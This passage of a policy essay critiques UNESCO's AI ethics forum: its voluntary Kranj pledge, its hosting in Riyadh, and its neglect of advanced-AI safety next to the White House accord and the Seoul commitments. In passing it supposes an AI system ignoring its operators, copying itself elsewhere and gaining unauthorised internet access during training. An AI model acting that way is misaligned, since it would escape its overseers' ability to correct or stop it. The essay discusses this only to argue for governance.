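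Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give "the illusion" of significant action when nothing has changed. They recommend that commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results. The Kranj pledge falls short of all three recommendations. A card network, a cooking technology firm and a developer of large language models signed the same two-page pledge, and it is hard to say what would break it.

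*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 large companies in 11 sectors. A language model searched their public documents and recorded an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to the results.

About 44% of the companies said publicly that they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no AI impact assessment. Many of these firms may carry out assessments without publishing them, so Thomson Reuters may have overstated the finding when it reported that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

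Only 13% of the companies said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 7% of the whole sample, named the EU AI Act, which is binding law. Few companies can therefore have said they followed the Recommendation, though its exact share is uncertain because firms may have been able to name more than one framework.

The survey covers patterns across regions and sectors and does not evaluate individual companies, so it is not a check on the Kranj signatories. Telefónica appears in three of its eight case studies of good practice. The examples may be sound, but UNESCO co-publishes the report and Telefónica has co-chaired UNESCO's council, so the report is not an independent judgement of the company.

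According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), an investor coalition pressed 44 technology companies on ethical AI between 2022 and 2024, and 19 of them published new AI principles during that period. The coalition then decided that principles were not enough and began asking how companies implemented them and who was accountable for doing so. UNESCO could ask the Kranj signatories the same questions.

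### The White House accord

A newer American pledge is also voluntary but much more specific. On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Riyadh forum, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. None of the six companies was among the eight that signed at Kranj.

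Like the Kranj letter, the accord is two pages long and creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

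The accord originally contained no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a first board committee review.

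The companies choose and pay their auditors and are due to hire them a month before the standards are required, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Still, on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no, while the Kranj signatories made no commitment that can be checked this way.

The accord is also much narrower. Its controls deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and with models that break into other systems. The four layers do not cover discrimination, culture or the environment, all of which the Recommendation covers. The American government also has leverage that UNESCO lacks, because it can regulate these companies and buys from them. UNESCO would find it harder to get dates from the companies, but it could have asked for dates when it drafted the letter.

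### What a pledge can still do

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try different methods before a law requires one, and that they can apply across countries with different legal systems. Wang and colleagues accept both points. A pledge also creates a public standard. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies only because those companies had made public promises, and a low score is embarrassing in a way it wouldn't be for a firm that had promised nothing.

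A pledge can sometimes gain legal force indirectly. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their own practices. But the pledge must be specific enough to be false, and the phrase "conscious of the need" is unlikely to meet that standard.

The other argument is that pledges are a step toward regulation. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until rules on the same subjects came into force, and the text of the 2026 accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that put some binding duties on developers, but his successor revoked it while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. This gives some support to pledges as a fallback, but it also means that a company can end up bound only by its own promise, as Wagner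 and Metzinger feared.

In the case of Kranj, the defence is strongest as an argument about what UNESCO could do next. The letter's four themes would be a reasonable basis for annual reports by the signatories, most of which are large enough to write one easily.

### Riyadh as host

Saudi officials openly presented hosting the 2026 forum as a sign of their country's international standing. Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says* quotes Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, the culture minister and chair of the national commission that deals with UNESCO. He said that hosting reflected the Kingdom's advanced international position and its firm commitment to responsible AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*, drawing on the state news agency, described "growing international confidence in Saudi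 Arabia's standing".

The day after the forum closed, Hassan (2026) reported in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* that ICAIRE, the Saudi research centre that helped to organise the event, had also praised the host. ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices, so the praise came from within UNESCO's network.

Slovenia and Thailand presumably wanted some credit for hosting, as every host does. The objection to Riyadh is that the Recommendation protects privacy and freedom of expression, while the Saudi state has severely punished people for what they write online. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2023 that a court had sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on X and YouTube. After an appeal, he received 30 years in prison instead. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent in a case about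 access to the private data of the government's critics.

Rights groups have also objected to Riyadh as a venue for UN technology meetings. When the UN's Internet Governance Forum met there in December 2024, Amnesty International and other organisations called on the authorities to free people jailed for online speech. Critics could easily make the same argument about a forum on AI ethics.

UNESCO had also made a difficult choice of host before Riyadh, when it held the 2025 forum in Bangkok. In 2022 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, and two partners found that someone had used Pegasus spyware against at least 30 Thai activists, academics and lawyers. They did not conclusively identify the operator, but they pointed to signs of a link to the Thai government.

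The case for holding the forum in Riyadh is that nearly all the world's states belong to UNESCO, and it can't promote a universal text only in countries that already follow it. Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* reports that Khaled El-Enany, who now leads UNESCO, called the forum an opportunity to spur international cooperation and stressed that no country could govern AI alone. Saudi Arabia also pays for a research centre on AI ethics and has money to spend on AI in poorer countries, which were a main concern of the ministerial statement in Riyadh.

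This is a reasonable argument for engagement, but UNESCO could still ask for something in return for the boost hosting gives to a government's reputation. It could make hosting conditional on an independent assessment of a few government AI systems, using UNESCO's own Ethical Impact Assessment, and on a public session where local and exiled critics could question the results. A host with a good record would lose little by agreeing, while for a government like Saudi Arabia's, agreeing would be a concession and far better evidence of commitment than a minister's statement.

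## How much attention the forum gives to the safety of advanced AI

The forum can't bind anyone, but UNESCO and its hosts decide what ministers and experts discuss there. Critics often complain that AI ethics bodies neglect the safety of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The complaint is usually about the field as a whole, so it needs to be checked against the forum's agenda and, separately, against the Recommendation, because UNESCO can hold a session on a wider subject even if the Recommendation is narrow.

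People who work on the safety of advanced AI worry about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also worry about loss of human control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct it or shut it down. They want developers to test models before release and to contain them until then by cutting them off from systems they could damage or escape into. Bias and privacy are separate problems, since a fully controllable system can still discriminate.

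### The Recommendation's safety provisions

UNESCO's text has two sentences on safety and security, one of its ten principles. UNESCO first says that "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)" should be avoided, prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life. It then says it expects privacy-protecting access to data to make AI safer by allowing better training and validation. Good data helps a medical system diagnose accurately, but it does much less to reduce the danger from a model that can write attack code, because that danger comes from the model working well.

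The provisions on human oversight are stronger. Where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply". People may hand over control "in limited contexts", but the choice to do so and the responsibility remain theirs. A later sentence adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".

These are sensible rules for a hospital or an army deciding how much to delegate. They assume that people can take back control when they want it. That assumption would fail if a system ignored instructions or copied itself to another machine, and the Recommendation has no provision for how to respond. It also has nothing on catastrophic risk, containment or halting the training of a model. The word "existential" appears once, in a passage about humanity's dependence on nature.

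Some of the policy advice could still apply to advanced AI. Under this advice, developers should widely test any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before they release it, and a model that helps to make weapons would surely qualify. States and companies should also keep paying for research into safety risks. Governments and international organisations should lead on safety and write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". None of the forum's best-known results, from the Kranj pledge to the network of supervisors, is such a standard.

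The strictest rule of caution is in the chapter on the environment. If nobody can show that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". The drafters could have written the same rule for dangerous capabilities. They finished in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, which partly excuses the omission, but researchers had been writing about loss of control long before then.

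### Did the Recommendation already hold the necessary safeguards?

UNESCO had an early chance to address the gap. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. UNESCO responded eight days later by urging governments to put the Recommendation into effect immediately, saying that it provided all the necessary safeguards (Musto, 2023, *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI*).

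This claim holds up fairly well for part of the letter. Besides the pause, the signatories wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and help with economic disruption. The Recommendation covers all of these in some form, but not the pause or the letter's proposal that regulators track the most capable systems and the large computing facilities used to train them.

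The claim was wrong about advanced AI. The Recommendation tells states to develop safety standards, so in March 2023 UNESCO was counting a request for safeguards as a safeguard. UNESCO also changed the subject in its statement. The letter had raised the question of whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but the concerns that Musto reports from UNESCO are discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. These are serious problems, and the letter raised disinformation too, but a country could deal with all of them and be no better prepared for a model that escapes control.

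UNESCO had a stronger case when it said that industry self-regulation was "clearly not sufficient". Ten months later, at Kranj, it collected voluntary signatures from companies, which did not include the leading developers of advanced AI.

### What the forum discussed in Bangkok and Riyadh

The best-documented part of the agenda is the research workshop in Bangkok, where researchers presented 36 abstracts. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* summarises the 12 that won prizes or honourable mentions. None of the 12 is about the safety of advanced AI, if that is defined fairly strictly as work whose main subject is dangerous capabilities, loss of control, containment, or the testing of general-purpose models before release.

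Four of the 12 papers are about education, four about national or regional AI policy, two about older people, one about bias in recruitment and one about the Ethical Impact Assessment. One of the two on older people describes a phone app that reminds patients to take their medicine and reads electronic tags on pill bottles. The paper that comes closest to addressing the safety of advanced AI is from AI Safety Asia, but it presents a website that tracks AI policies in 11 Southeast Asian countries. Counting any call for human oversight would add a paper on automated marking of students' work, which has very little to do with advanced AI.

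The other 24 abstracts were probably not very different, although prizes reflect the judges' taste. IRCAI's announcement of the proceedings lists governance frameworks, the environment, gender, culture, health and ethical impact assessment as examples of the topics across all 36, but not safety. The call for papers also tied the workshop's social science and policy track to the Recommendation's policy areas, so a researcher with a paper on containment would have had to present it as governance.

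The sessions for ministers and officials are harder to classify. For Riyadh, the UN's *Session Program* (2026) shows a single block on the afternoon of 15 September, with no session titles. For Bangkok, IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, mentions a panel on women leaders in AI policy, and BRIDGES names two side events, one on ethical AI in a time of global insecurity and one on governance in the Asia-Pacific. None of the three titles refers to advanced AI, but three events from a four-day meeting are too few to support a conclusion, and a panel with a general title could still discuss safety at length.

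Riyadh's organisers put safety on the agenda. Okaz (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reported before the opening that the sessions would cover challenges related to "safety, privacy, bias, and the digital divide". "Safety" here could mean almost anything, from making chatbots safe for children to preventing loss of control over AI. The call for Riyadh's research workshop is also ambiguous. In it, IRCAI noted that "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had raised new questions and underlined the Recommendation's "prescience". However, the suggested topics focused on implementation and the policy areas. An abstract on the control of AI agents might have fitted under the last topic, the future of ethical governance, but the organisers didn't ask for one.

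### A change of tone in Riyadh

The opening speeches were more direct. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, referred to concerns about how fast advanced AI was developing, according to Xinhua's Arabic-language dispatch. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said the forum was meeting amid growing concern about AI safety and about oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. He also mentioned energy, water and jobs. Åsa Regnér of UNESCO said that AI was advancing at "unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace", Xinhua reported.

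This is quite different from UNESCO's position in 2023 that the safeguards already existed, though the proposed remedy had changed less. Alghamdi proposed building on UNESCO's principles with enforceable policies, tools for managing risk and institutions able to use them. He pointed to a national framework for managing AI risk that Saudi Arabia had launched that year. Such a framework might well cover advanced systems, but he is not reported to have said how a government would test or contain one.

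On the last day, the state-run Saudi Press Agency returned to more familiar questions. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Riyadh, Global Dialogue Advances Toward a Responsible AI Future* (2026), it asks where human responsibility begins and ends, and who bears the consequences of algorithms' decisions. These questions are about who is to blame, and the Recommendation answers them well, but they don't address whether anyone can stop the system.

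### The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 show what non-binding meetings can do about the safety of advanced AI. The Bletchley Declaration recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments there also backed what became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. That edition treats loss of control as one risk among many and describes the experts' disagreements about it.

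At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The Seoul commitments are as voluntary as the Kranj pledge, but their signatories promised to publish something specific.

UNESCO's forum has nothing comparable to the report or the Seoul commitments. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024, before the summits moved closer to UNESCO's agenda. The meetings in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 gave much more attention to investment, economic benefits and access for poorer countries. The early summits were also small, while the forum is open to all UNESCO members. Many of the governments left out of Bletchley had few other places to discuss advanced AI with its developers.

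### What the Recommendation would require if containment failed

Suppose a company is training its most capable model, and the model gains internet access it was never meant to have. The company has to decide whether to stop training, how to repair the containment, and when it is safe to start again.

The Recommendation offers little that would settle any of this. Its advice on testing concerns systems about to go on the market, and this model is still in research. Its general principles do apply, because it defines a system's life cycle as beginning with research. The company should therefore prevent unwanted harms, assess the risk and keep its work open to audit, and a person or company should be answerable for whatever the model did. A pause would be a reasonable way to follow these principles, but so would a memo and a software fix. The Recommendation doesn't specify when a developer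 should stop, whom it should tell, or who should check the repairs before training restarts.

The Seoul commitments come closer because they include a promise to stop under some conditions, although each company sets those conditions. Under both the commitments and the Recommendation, the company alone would decide whether to pause. Voluntary AI governance generally has this gap, but it is larger in the Recommendation.

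### Is this UNESCO's job?

UNESCO's mandate is a good reason for it not to test models for dangerous capabilities, but a poor reason for leaving the safety of advanced AI out of a research workshop. The forum exists to promote the Recommendation, whose first paragraph limits it to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", which is education, science, culture and communication. But science is part of that mandate, and the Recommendation itself gives international organisations a leading role in AI safety.

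The division of labour within the United Nations is a better defence, and it became much stronger in 2026. The Recommendation commits UNESCO to avoid duplicating other agencies' work, and the UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It presented the findings in Geneva in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD, a think tank that covers UN negotiations. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, summarised one finding as "no scientific guarantee" that AI agents will follow instructions.

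The UN published the text of António Guterres's opening speech under the headline *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, which puts safety first. UNESCO was closely involved in the event. *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, names UNESCO's Director-General among the heads of the joint secretariat.

A scientific panel and a dialogue open to every government already exist, so UNESCO doesn't need to create its own. But UNESCO had helped run the meeting where the panel gave its warning, only two months before the Riyadh forum opened. The forum could have held a session on what the panel's findings mean for ministries of education, science and culture without duplicating anyone's work. Avoiding duplication is also a weaker defence for the earlier forums in Prague, Kranj and Bangkok, because the panel didn't exist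 then.

Many governments would say they have more urgent problems. A country with no company training advanced AI can do little about how companies in California contain their systems, but it can stop its own welfare agency from using a discriminatory one, and it may badly need computing power and trained staff. Some UN officials have shared this view. According to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin argued in July 2025 that the biggest risk was the rush to put AI everywhere without understanding the effects, not AI eliminating humanity. Her deputy's remarks in Riyadh fourteen months later had a different emphasis, but two speeches aren't enough to show a change of policy.

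These governments reasonably prioritize present harms and access, which justifies most but not all of the forum's agenda. A model that can break into networks can attack a hospital in any country, including countries with no say over how the developer tests it. Governments without AI companies arguably have the most to gain from pressing for international standards, because they can't regulate the developers directly.

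Fadi Daou of Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics organisation, spoke at Kranj and objected from the opposite side. Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024) reports his complaint that AI governance focused on regulation and risk management, when he thought it should primarily set strategy and raise money for inclusive, responsible innovation. Daou was criticising AI governance in general, and Globethics praised the forum itself for reflecting a shift "from concern to engagement". He also thought education was underrepresented, but it was well represented among the Bangkok prizes a year later.

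Daou was right that rules alone won't give a poor country useful AI, and a forum that spent four days on catastrophe would be of little help to most of the ministers attending. But his objection doesn't apply well to advanced AI, which the forum had barely discussed. Money for innovation and attention to safety also compete less than he implied. ICT4Peace calls safety research and agreed thresholds the "license to continue" for innovation. Globethics has since published *Harnessing the power of AI* (2026), the report of an AI safety dialogue at its own 2025 conference. Two sessions on advanced AI in a programme of more than 30 would leave over nine-tenths of the sessions for other subjects.
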